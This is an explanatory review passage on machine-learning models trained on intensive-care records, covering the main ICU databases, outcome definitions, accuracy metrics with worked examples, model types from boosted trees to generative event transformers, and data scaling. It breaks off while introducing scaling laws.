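# Clinical time-series models trained on intensive-care records: data scaling, patient privacy and reliability

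## Intensive-care records and the databases built from them

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward where staff monitor critically ill patients continuously and support failing organs with ventilators, dialysis machines and drugs. The hospital stores each patient's measurements, diagnoses, treatments and notes in a digital file called the electronic health record (EHR). Since the 1990s researchers have assembled these records into databases, and they now train models on them to estimate whether a patient will soon die, develop sepsis or lose kidney function. The models work on clinical time series, which are a patient's repeated measurements and treatments, each with the time it was recorded. Three questions that depend on what the records contain remain open to different degrees: whether the models improve with more data, what they can reveal about the patients in that data, and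 whether a doctor should act on their output.

### How a measurement reaches the record

The bedside monitor is the densest source of data. It continuously measures heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, as well as blood pressure in patients who have a catheter in an artery. Hospitals archive only a small part of this data. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports that in American hospitals using a remote-monitoring service from Philips, the system collects a value every minute and the archive keeps the median of each five-minute period. Nobody checks these values, so the archive can include readings from a loose sensor.

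Nurses enter or confirm vital signs on a chart that usually has one column per hour, and they add observations such as pain and level of consciousness. Each entry records both the time the measurement applies to and the time staff verified it. The gap between them matters for warning systems, because a heart rate charted for 14:00 may not have been verified until 14:40.

Laboratory results, such as blood tests, are sparser than charted observations. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports a mean of 380 laboratory results per hospital admission at one Boston hospital, compared with 4,579 charted observations.

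Drug records have the most gaps. A good record of a drug infused into a vein by a pump gives the start, end, rate and amount. In the Philips hospitals, staff either enter infusions by hand or rely on a link to the hospital's own record, and 56 of the 208 hospitals have no infusion data. Many drug tables list orders, which do not prove that the patient got the drug. The Boston hospital dealt with this between 2014 and 2016 by having nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023).

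Staff also choose what to measure based on what worries them. In the Philips data, heart rate is recorded for 96% of stays. Intracranial pressure, which requires a probe inside the skull, is recorded for only 0.8%, but those patients have 1,610 readings each on average, or about 134 hours' worth. A missing value is therefore informative, because it often means that no clinician saw a reason to take the measurement.

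Dense data are one reason clinical machine learning took hold early in intensive care. Johnson and colleagues also point to patients' acute illness and need for immediate treatment, which give a prediction some chance of being useful. Outcomes are also known quickly. In the Boston data, the median ICU stay was 2.1 days, and 11.5% of the adults died in hospital. Intensive-care doctors also already had risk formulas. One of them, APACHE IV, uses logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a number between 0 and 1) to estimate the probability of death from measurements in the first 24 hours, the diagnosis and any chronic illness. Hospitals use it mainly to compare their results with those of other hospitals.

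The field stood apart because outsiders could get the data. The original MIMIC database of the 1990s held monitor recordings for just over 90 patients, with demographic details copied from paper. Its successors cover tens of thousands of patients. Most of them are on PhysioNet, an online archive that has supported tens of thousands of research papers over 25 years, according to PhysioNet (2026).

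### The main databases

Most of the research databases come from a single hospital or hospital group. The exception is eICU, which Pollard and colleagues built from the Philips service. All the creators remove patients' identities before releasing the data, and researchers sign an agreement to get access.

| Database | Place | Years | ICU stays | Interval between vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
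| MIMIC-III | Boston, US | 2001–2012 | 53,423 (adults), plus 7,870 newborns | about 1 hour |
| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | Boston, US | 2008–2022 | 94,458 | about 1 hour |
| eICU | 208 hospitals, US | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 5 minutes (monitor); usually 1 hour (nurse) |
| HiRID | Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,905 | 2 minutes |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam, Netherlands | 2003–2016 (2026 release: to 2023) | 23,106 (2026 release: about 78,000) | 5 minutes, as processed for research |
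| PIC | Hangzhou, China | 2010–2018 | 13,941 (children) | nurses' entries; 5 minutes during surgery |
| SafeICU | New Delhi, India | 2015–2024 | 984 in its first study (children) | 15 seconds |

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The current release, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), includes the pandemic years 2020 to 2022, which raised the number of ICU stays from 73,181 to 94,458. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012, so a researcher who trains a model on one and tests it on the other is testing partly on the same patients. The creators gave every patient a new identifier in MIMIC-IV, so researchers cannot use identifiers to match patients across the two.

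eICU covers a wider range of hospitals than the other databases, which come largely from big academic centres. Of its 208 hospitals, 189 are not teaching hospitals and 46 have fewer than 100 beds. HiRID is narrower but more detailed. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes data from a single 60-bed unit, with 681 variables and a value every two minutes for most of what the monitors measure.

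The Dutch data archive DANS, in *How to reuse data* (2026), describes a new version of AmsterdamUMCdb with about 78,000 admissions of 65,000 patients from the city's two merged university hospitals. It is due for release in stages. Results from before 2026 are based on the older version, which has 23,106 admissions.

These databases include few children, whose physiology differs from that of adults. *PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a database from a Hangzhou hospital in which the median age is 0.8 years and the most common group of diagnoses is congenital malformation. The hospital had no system for storing bedside monitor data, so PIC has only the readings nurses wrote down, except during operations. It has roughly 170 charted observations per admission, a small fraction of the Boston figure, but about twice as many laboratory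 results as Boston. SafeICU provides some of the monitor data that PIC lacks. *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings* (Devadiga, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) introduced it with recordings every 15 seconds from an eight-bed children's unit. This first study used only 621 children, which is very few for machine learning, but their 984 stays contain 144,271 hours of monitoring.

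The counts in the table are not fully comparable because the sources define stays and patients differently. In MIMIC-IV, a patient who leaves the ICU for a planned operation on another ward and then returns has two stays. Devadiga and colleagues start a new stay whenever monitoring stops for more than 24 hours. HiRID gives every ICU admission its own patient number, so researchers cannot tell when two admissions belong to the same person, and a random split may put that person in both the training and test data.

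### What the models predict

The oldest prediction target is death, either at any point before discharge or within a fixed window such as the next 24 hours. A model can update a fixed-window prediction every hour as new values come in. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, use this kind of prediction throughout, with windows of 24 hours for decompensation (deterioration that ends in death) and respiratory failure, 8 hours for circulatory failure and 48 hours for kidney function.

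The record gives a time of death, but researchers have to compute most other outcomes from the measurements. Circulatory failure means, roughly, blood pressure that is too low or held up only by drugs, together with rising lactate in the blood, which shows that tissues are short of oxygen. Acute kidney injury appears as a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, or a fall in urine output. Sepsis, an organ-damaging reaction to infection, is harder to identify because there is no single test for it. Researchers usually infer its onset from orders for antibiotics and cultures combined with worsening organ function. Many patients already have sepsis on arrival (it was the largest group of admission diagnoses in eICU, at 16%), so researchers have to exclude them when building a model to predict onset.

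The choice of rule can be quite arbitrary. Devadiga and colleagues define shock in children by dividing heart rate by systolic blood pressure and comparing the result with a limit for the child's age, which falls from 2.3 in the first three months to 0.77 after the age of twelve. Their model tries to predict eight hours ahead whether the ratio will cross that limit, and its inputs include both vital signs. A crossing is easier to check than a doctor's diagnosis of shock, but the two may not coincide.

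Length of stay is the last of the usual prediction tasks, and hospitals want to predict it so they can plan beds. A few very long stays pull up the average. In PIC the mean ICU stay is 9.3 days, although three-quarters of stays are shorter than 9.2 days. Researchers often avoid this problem by predicting only whether a stay will exceed a certain number of days.

### Measuring accuracy

To define the usual measures, suppose a model estimates the risk of death for each of ten patients. Ann (80%) and Dov (30%) die. Ben (50%), Carla (40%) and the other six (2% each) survive.

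An alarm needs a threshold. If the threshold is 30% or above, the alarm sounds for Ann, Ben, Carla and Dov. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alarm sounds, here 2 of 2 (100%). **Specificity** is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it does not sound, here 6 of 8 (75%). **Positive predictive value**, also known as precision, is the share of alarms that are correct, here 2 of 4 (50%). If the threshold were 60%, the alarm would sound only for Ann. Specificity and positive predictive value would rise to 100%, but sensitivity would fall to 50% because the alarm would miss Dov.

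The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) calculate it by counting such pairs in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. Two deaths and eight survivors make 16 pairs. Of the two patients who died, Ann scores above all eight survivors and Dov above six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

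The **AUPRC** is the area under the curve that plots precision against sensitivity. When patients are ranked from highest score to lowest, the first death comes when 1 of 1 alarms is correct and the second when 2 of 4 are. The usual stepwise calculation averages the two precisions, 1 and 0.5, to get 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome's frequency, here 0.2, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret unless that frequency is reported with it.

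**Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The four patients with the higher scores have a mean predicted risk of 50%, and half of them died, so the two agree exactly, though four patients are too few to show much. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.875 because the order is the same, but the model then predicts one death among those four patients when two occurred. The halved scores are still good enough for deciding whom to see first, but a doctor weighing a risky treatment against a 30% chance of death needs the risk itself to be accurate.

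**External validation** means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Suppose the ten patients come from the hospital that supplied the training data, and a second hospital admits milder cases. Two patients also die at the second hospital, one with Ann's score and one with Dov's, but 40 survive instead of eight. Of those survivors, five have Ben's score, five have Carla's and 30 have a score of 2%.

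| Alarm at 30% | Home hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of death | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 75% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 17% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AUPRC | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Mean predicted risk among alarms | 50% | 47% |
| Deaths among alarms | 50% | 17% |

The model ranks patients exactly as well as before, but five in six alarms are now false, and the predicted risks for patients who trigger alarms are nearly three times too high. The cause is a change in the frequency of death, which is the only difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it is now used on. A difference between training data and the data a model is used on is called **distribution shift**.

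Hospitals differ in many ways at once. In the comparison by Burger and colleagues, the frequency of the circulatory-failure label is 7% in eICU and 31% in HiRID. The difference is presumably due partly to sicker patients in Bern, where HiRID was collected, and partly to how often each hospital measures what the definition requires. Treatment policies also differ, as do recording intervals, which range from 15 seconds in New Delhi to about an hour in Boston.

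Databases from several countries let researchers test for these effects without setting up a new collaboration each time. For example, *Continuous and early prediction of future moderate and severe Acute Kidney Injury* includes external validation across countries and draws on MIMIC-III, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb and Margherita Tre, an Italian database with 60,430 admissions from 27 centres.

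## How a patient's stay becomes a risk estimate

Suppose Eva, who is 67 and has pneumonia, enters an ICU at 14:00. A monitor records her heart rate throughout the day. In the second hour, a lactate test gives a normal result of 1.8 mmol/L. In the tenth hour, her blood pressure falls, so a doctor orders another test, which gives 4.0. A third test in the twentieth hour gives 2.4. Nobody tests her bilirubin, a measure of liver function. After 24 hours, a model estimates from this record the probability that she will die in hospital.

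Her record now holds hundreds of heart rate readings, three lactate results and no bilirubin result, but most statistical methods need the same inputs for every patient. Researchers either convert the record to a grid of regular time steps, or keep it as a list of timed events and use a model that accepts lists of any length.

### The hourly grid

The grid has one row per variable and one column per hour. When an hour contains several values, the software keeps their average or the last one. When an hour contains none, it usually carries the last value forward. Eva has no bilirubin value to carry, so the software fills every hour with the average bilirubin of the training patients. A second grid marks real measurements with 1 and filled-in values with 0. Some models also take the time since each variable was last measured.

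| Hour of Eva's stay | 2 | 3 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate as measured | 1.8 | | 4.0 | | 2.4 | |
| Lactate carried forward | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Flag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Age of filled-in value (hours) | | 1 | | 6 | | 4 |

Carrying values forward hides staff's choices about what to measure, such as the doctor's decision to repeat Eva's lactate test. The flags restore that information. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2016) measured how informative these choices are in MIMIC-III by correlating the share of missing values for each variable with death and with diagnoses. It found both correlations, usually strongest for the variables that staff measure most often.

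The drawback is that flags depend on doctors' testing habits as well as patients' conditions. If a hospital tests lactate only when someone is worried, a flag of 1 signals danger. A model trained there would overestimate the risk of most patients at a hospital that includes lactate in every admission panel, where the same flag means nothing. A change of testing policy within one hospital would have a similar effect. Recording habits do differ a lot between hospitals. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, found an average of 118.4 distinct events per year in Columbia University's records and 28.6 in Stanford's, a gap they attribute to differences in both patients and recording.

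### Boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees, of which XGBoost is the best-known version, use little information about the order of events. Each variable becomes a few summary statistics, so Eva's lactate becomes a minimum of 1.8, a median of 2.4, a maximum of 4.0 and perhaps a count of three. A decision tree then groups patients by thresholds, such as whether the maximum lactate is above 3.5 and, if so, whether the patient is over 65, and assigns a number to each final group.

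A single tree gives only a rough estimate, so the training program fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. Eva's score starts at the log-odds of the death rate among the training patients, which is −2.2 if 10% of them died. Each tree then adds the number for the group it puts her in. If those numbers total 0.9, her score ends at −1.3, which converts to a risk of 21%.

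Preparing the inputs takes little work. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues used summary statistics for the 30 most frequent numeric variables, dropped any with more than 90% of values missing and filled the remaining gaps with medians. The choice of tree software also makes little difference to performance. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, which used only MIMIC-IV vital signs from the first 24 hours, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.803, CatBoost 0.801 and LightGBM 0.798.

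It is less clear how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring the order of measurements. *Revisiting the MIMIC-IV Benchmark* (Lovon-Melgarejo, Ben-Haddi and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient boosting with either separate values for each time window (2,766 inputs) or one average per variable (1,110 inputs). The AUROC for predicting death was 0.86 both times. However, 1,034 of the 1,110 inputs were diagnosis codes, and a language model trained on the diagnoses alone reached 0.87, so this is a weak test of whether timing matters. Coders also assign MIMIC's diagnosis codes for billing after discharge, so the codes may contain information that no doctor had at the time of the prediction.

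### Recurrent networks and decay

A recurrent neural network goes through the grid one hour at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, known as the hidden state, that summarises the stay so far. In the common version, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the hourly update is

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate state

The network uses the current hour's inputs and the old state to compute the candidate state and the gate z, a value between 0 and 1. The closer z is to 1, the more the candidate replaces the old state. After hour 24, a final layer converts the state into an estimate of Eva's risk.

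With carried-forward inputs, the network gets a lactate of 4.0 at hour 19, exactly as if the blood had just come back from the laboratory. Che and colleagues designed GRU-D (the D stands for decay) to let old values fade towards the average. For a value that is δ hours old, the model computes

γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

filled-in value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × training average

Training fits a separate w and b for each variable. Suppose that for lactate w is 0.1 and b is 0, and that the training average is 2.0. At hour 16 Eva's last result, 4.0, is six hours old, so γ is exp(−0.6), or 0.55, and the filled-in value is 0.55 × 4.0 + 0.45 × 2.0 = 3.1. Three hours later, with no new result, it is 2.8. GRU-D applies a similar decay to the hidden state before each update, which weakens the older parts of the summary. It also takes the flags as inputs.

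Che and colleagues tested GRU-D on 19,714 MIMIC-III admissions, using 99 variables from the first 48 hours, and on a smaller public ICU dataset. It predicted outcomes better than GRUs that filled missing values with averages, carried the last value forward, or took missingness flags and time gaps as extra inputs. In the smaller dataset, the learned decay curves were nearly flat for most variables and steep for a few, including temperature, breathing rate and arterial pH.

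The formula assumes that the body tends to return to its usual state. This is reasonable for heart rate after a fright, but less so for creatinine in a patient whose kidneys have failed, because the level keeps rising until someone starts dialysis. Training can slow the decay for such a variable, but GRU-D can still only move an old value towards the average.

### Transformers on timed measurements

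A transformer takes each measurement as a triplet of its name, value and time, so it does not need the grid. Eva's second lactate is (lactate, 4.0, hour 10). Her record is a set of these triplets, with none for bilirubin, so there is no missing value to fill in. The network converts each triplet into a vector (a list of numbers).

The vectors then exchange information through an operation called attention. From each event i the network computes a query vector qᵢ, and from each event j a key vector kⱼ. The weight that event i gives to event j is

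exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ the sum of the same term over all events

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the network replaces each event's vector with a weighted average of information from all the events. The lactate of 4.0 can thus draw directly on the fall in blood pressure minutes earlier, or on a kidney diagnosis from a previous admission. A recurrent network would have to carry that diagnosis through every step in between. The price is computing time, which grows with the square of the number of events, so designers set a limit.

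In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) used a transformer that takes up to 2,048 events as a comparison. They first selected 15% of the events in each record, hid most of them and trained the network to restore the originals. This stage requires no outcome labels, so it can use every patient. They then added a final layer and trained the whole network on the outcome of interest. A **foundation model** is a model trained on broad data in this way, without task labels, and then reused for many prediction tasks.

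A model that doesn't use the grid is still affected by local testing habits. A lactate event is in the list only because someone ordered the test, so the list contains the same information as the flags.

### Generative event models

A generative event model treats the record as a sequence of coded events and learns to predict the next one. *Intensive Care as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Liventsev and Fritz, 2024) turned MIMIC-IV into a stream of 481 million events of 87,899 types, in which each admission ends with a discharge event and death is one kind of discharge. The risk of dying is the probability of death relative to the other kinds of discharge. The most common event such a model is trained to predict is "Safety Measures", a nursing entry with no numerical value, which occurs 9.6 million times, compared with 6.8 million for heart rate.

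The best-known model of this kind is ETHOS, which Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*. Its units, known as tokens, come from a fixed set of rules:

- A laboratory result becomes a token for the test and a token for the decile of the value, meaning which tenth of the training values it falls into.
- A drug becomes up to three tokens, cut from its code in the international ATC classification, in which related drugs share their first characters.
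- A gap of five minutes or more becomes one of 13 time tokens, the shortest covering 5 to 15 minutes and the longest standing for six months. The exact times are then deleted.

Part of Eva's first day might look like this, if 1.8 falls in the sixth decile and 4.0 in the tenth:

| What happened | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Lactate of 1.8 | lactate; decile 6 |
| 30 minutes pass | 15 minutes to 1 hour |
| Dose of the antibiotic ceftriaxone (J01DD04) | J01; D; D04 |
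| Several hours pass | one token for a gap of that length |
| Lactate of 4.0 | lactate; decile 10 |

Six tokens at the front give fixed facts such as sex, race and approximate age.

Deciles put every test on the same scale and make extreme errors in the data harmless, but they are too coarse for the extreme values that matter in intensive care. If a lactate of 4.0 is in the top decile, it gets the same token as a lactate of 12, which often means that a patient is close to death. ETHOS also leaves out MIMIC's table of bedside chart entries, so Eva's sequence would not include her hourly heart rates and blood pressures. The first version of ETHOS therefore modeled hospital records more than ICU time series.

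The model is a transformer in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. It assigns a probability to a whole record by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the network to make real records as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all tokens. If the model gives decile 10 a probability of 25% after Eva's second lactate token, that step adds 1.39 to the total, compared with 0.69 if the probability were 50%. To lower the total across all patients, the network must learn regularities, such as that lactate tends to rise when infection gets worse.

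*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports that MIMIC-IV in this coding has 228,508 training patients and about 290 million tokens. The median record has 337 tokens, and the longest has 221,352. ETHOS uses at most 2,048 tokens at a time, which is enough for most patients but can cut off the history of those with long or repeated stays.

### Reading off a risk of death

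Renc and colleagues estimated a patient's risk of death by having ETHOS continue the patient's record, because the model has no direct output for that risk. ETHOS draws the next token at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until a discharge or death token appears. They generated 20 continuations for each patient and used the fraction that ended in death as the estimated risk. If three of Eva's continuations end in death, her estimated risk is 0.15. The estimate can take only 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

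On 7,483 ICU admissions in which 7% of patients died, the AUROC for death in the ICU was 0.927 when the simulation started at ICU admission and 0.928 when it started 24 hours later, in patients who were still in the ICU. The two groups are not identical, but one would expect a difference this small from a model with no bedside chart data from the first day. Renc and colleagues computed these figures from a smooth curve fitted to the available points. This tends to give a slightly larger area than joining the points with straight lines, so the results are not strictly comparable with AUROCs from models with continuous scores.

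Twenty futures give only a rough estimate of a single patient's risk. If the model's own probability of death for Eva were 10%, there would be a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none of her futures ended in death, which would make her estimate zero. For a patient at 2%, that chance is 67%. More futures help, but generating them takes a lot of computing. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* that they needed more than 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate the futures for one published study. They also calculate that, for an outcome that affects 1 patient in 10,000, a patient at ten times the average risk would score higher than an average patient less than 10% of the time, even with 100 futures.

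Their remedy uses probabilities the model already computes. At every step of a simulated future, the model assigns the death token some probability, even when it draws another token. Suppose these probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 along one of Eva's futures, and she survives. Simple counting scores this future as 0. The first new method, SCOPE, adds the probabilities to get 0.08. The second, REACH, generates futures in which the model cannot draw the death token, and computes the chance of at least one death: 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.078. Averaged over many futures, both methods give the same risk as counting. REACH is never noisier than counting, but SCOPE can be, and it can even produce a risk above 1.

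Solo and colleagues tested the methods on MIMIC-IV, predicting from the first 24 hours of each stay. For hospital death, counting needed about 33,000 tokens per patient to come within 0.01 of the AUROC obtained by counting over 100 futures, while SCOPE needed about 6,000. For dangerously high sodium, a rare event, counting needed 85 times as many tokens as SCOPE. SCOPE did not reduce the number of tokens needed for ICU admission, probably because earlier entries in the record usually indicate that it is coming.

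Neither method corrects a model whose futures are unrealistic. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) simulated 14-day courses for 670 ICU patients and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the frequencies of events drifted from the real ones. Even after recalibration, the drift grew by about 0.04 each time the simulation doubled in length, up to 256 events. The handling of futures that end early can also affect the estimate. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) describes a model that runs 50 futures and replaces any in which the record ends before the prediction window does. Its estimates therefore apply to patients whose records continue, who may differ from those whose records stop.

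The alternative is to skip the futures. After the last token of Eva's first day, the network holds an internal vector h that summarises the sequence, with 768 numbers in the case of ETHOS. Researchers can freeze the network, collect these vectors for patients whose outcome they know and fit an ordinary logistic regression:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

This takes one pass through the network and gives a continuous risk, but it needs labelled patients and a new set of weights w for every outcome. A pool of simulated futures can instead be used to answer any question that the tokens can express, including ones nobody considered during training.

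There is little direct evidence on which approach is more accurate. Keoliya and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by training two versions of GPT-2, a small transformer, on records. One predicted risk directly from the record. The other first predicted the coming events one by one and then computed a risk from them. The direct version was better at predicting death within 12 hours (AUROC 0.760 against 0.711) and transfer to the ICU within 6 hours (0.888 against 0.860). The step-by-step version was better at predicting low blood sugar within 1 hour (0.792 against 0.734). Results were mixed for the other three targets, which were 1 to 1.5 hours ahead. The step-by-step version's worse results at the longer horizons are consistent with the drift in simulated futures.

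### Comparisons at one hospital

*Does Deep Learning REALLY Outperform Non-deep Machine Learning for Clinical Prediction* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.92 for three deep networks predicting sepsis in 40,336 ICU patients, and 0.75 for XGBoost. The comparison was uneven because XGBoost received summary statistics, while the networks received the full hourly series. Each series was padded to a common length with a special value, so the networks could also use the length of the record as a clue. The data preparation also filled gaps in earlier hours with later results, which would not yet be available at the bedside.

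The advantage did not appear in later work on sepsis. When Keoliya and colleagues predicted its onset in emergency patients, XGBoost and random forests (another tree method) both scored 0.69, GPT-2 scored 0.66, and Mamba, a newer type of sequence network, scored 0.61.

For death, three recent comparisons on MIMIC-IV point in different directions:

| AUROC for death | Boosted trees | Networks trained on records | General language model, no further training |
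|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues: in the ICU, predicted at ICU admission | 0.817 | 0.866 (event transformer) | 0.559 (Mistral-7B) |
| *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026): mortality | 0.882 | 0.896–0.963 | not tested |
| Keoliya and colleagues: within 12 hours | 0.812 | 0.711–0.787 | 0.861 (Qwen3-32B) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the inputs. Gupta and colleagues gave their transformer the measured values but gave XGBoost only the number of times each code appeared, so XGBoost could not distinguish a lactate of 12 from a lactate of 1. Keoliya and colleagues gave their tree models the values, and the trees had a higher AUROC than the trained networks. The order reversed on AUPRC, with 0.431 for Mamba and 0.328 for XGBoost, so Mamba's flags were more precise overall.

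The strongest evidence for pretrained networks comes from *One Loss to Rule Them All*, in which all six beat XGBoost at predicting mortality. The best network also scored well above XGBoost on length of stay, treated as a yes-or-no question (0.839 against 0.748). The networks had almost no advantage on diagnoses. For heart attack, XGBoost scored 0.807 and the networks scored 0.783 to 0.825. For stroke, XGBoost scored 0.708 and the networks scored 0.603 to 0.710. *LLM4EHR* (2026) also found that pretraining on MIMIC-IV time series improved predictions of hospital death based on the first 48 hours of data, but every model it tested predicted length of stay poorly.

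Jeanselme and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 14 tasks, most of them diagnoses and few specific to intensive care. They pretrained six foundation models separately on Columbia's records and on MIMIC-IV, then fitted logistic regressions to the models' internal vectors. They ranked the resulting predictors alongside the best conventional model, with 1 as the top rank. On MIMIC-IV, the foundation model MOTOR had an average rank of 1.33 for separating patients with and without the outcome, compared with 4.33 for the conventional model. The two tied at 4.67 for calibration. At Columbia, MOTOR again ranked first for separation but was worse calibrated than the conventional model. The foundation models' advantage was largest when there were few labelled patients, except for rare conditions.

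A network's pretraining task appears to matter more than its architecture. MOTOR learns to predict the time until future events. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, a transformer trained to predict only the next token scored 0.926 for mortality, while MOTOR scored 0.954 and a transformer trained on both the type and timing of events scored 0.963. Time seems less useful as an input. When Gupta and colleagues removed the time gaps from their model's input but kept the order of events, accuracy barely changed, whereas removing the measured values lowered it on every task.

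General language models are the least settled part of the comparison. Gupta and colleagues wrote out each event in words and asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for a prediction, but its answers were little better than guessing. After they trained the same model on written-out records and then on outcomes, it reached 0.887, the best result in their study. Replacing the words with arbitrary codes cut this to 0.772, which suggests that the model's knowledge of medical language helps. But the version with codes also did worse than the much smaller event transformer, so part of the drop may be because about 15,000 new symbols are hard to add to a network built for text.

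Qwen3-32B did far better without any such training, and it predicted hospital death better than every other model Keoliya and colleagues tested. It is larger than Mistral-7B, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a risk. Its prompt also included the latest radiology report when there was one, while the tree models received no text. For sepsis, its prompt included no radiology reports, and it scored 0.615, below both tree methods.

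Older models did poorly at this. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.61 from Llama 2 and Meditron, a related medical model, and with one of their two prompts Llama 2 gave no usable answer for 69% of patients. Newer models are better but still inconsistent. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) includes a small test scored with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In predicting death, GPT 5.2's score rose from 0.319 in one setting to 0.692 in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.396 to 0.286.

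The wording of the question also remains a problem. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared language models with a model trained on outcomes, using the same data from ICU patients with bleeding in the brain. The language models separated survivors from non-survivors moderately well, but their classifications at a given threshold changed with the prompt. Before using a language model's estimate as Eva's risk, a hospital would have to settle on one prompt and then calibrate the answers against real outcomes.

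## Accuracy and the amount of data from one hospital

A learning curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as its training set grows. To draw one, researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples of a database and test every version on the same held-out patients. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. John, Kors and colleagues (2020), in *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?*, fitted theirs with an inverse power law:

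accuracy = (1 − a) − b × x^(−c)

Here x is the amount of training data, 1 − a is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, b sets the size of the gap below the ceiling, and c sets how fast the gap closes. Suppose the ceiling is an AUROC of 0.85, b is 0.6 and c is 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.79 at x = 100, 0.82 at 400 and 0.835 at 1,600. Each fourfold increase in data raises the AUROC by half as much as the previous one.

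### Events and patients

John and colleagues measured x in outcome events, such as strokes, because the number of events tracked the speed of learning more closely than the number of patients did. A model has to learn what distinguishes patients who have the outcome from those who don't, and the size of the smaller group limits how well it can do this. Once the data include thousands of patients without the outcome, adding another thousand improves the model little.

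A database with many ICU stays can still contain few cases of the outcome a model is meant to predict. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three American health systems, 8.1% of ICU patients died in hospital, but only 0.2% developed severely low sodium after the first day. At those rates, 10,000 stays contain about 810 deaths and 20 cases of severely low sodium.

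Early studies suggested that many researchers had more data than they needed. John and colleagues drew 227 learning curves for logistic regression on American insurance claims. In the median case, they could discard 58.5% of the training data and lose only 0.01 in AUROC. But these were simple models, and most of the datasets had thousands of events. In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that neural networks needed much larger datasets than logistic regression or boosted trees to reach the same accuracy.

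Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, provide a small learning curve for intensive care. They trained a transformer from scratch to predict death, using samples from three databases:

| AUPRC for death | 1,000 stays | 5,000 stays | 9,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.371 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.261 | 0.350 | 0.384 |
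| eICU | 0.209 | 0.301 | 0.316 |

The first 4,000 extra stays added about 0.09 in every case, and the next 4,000 added between 0.01 and 0.03. The curves were still rising at 9,000 stays, about a tenth of the number MIMIC-IV now holds.

### Scaling laws

Pretraining changes what counts as data. A generative event model learns from every event in every record, whether or not the patient had the outcome of interest, so researchers measure its training data in tokens. They also have to choose the size of the model, meaning its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). A scaling law describes how the model's error depends on both. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, start from the form that is standard for language models:

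L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

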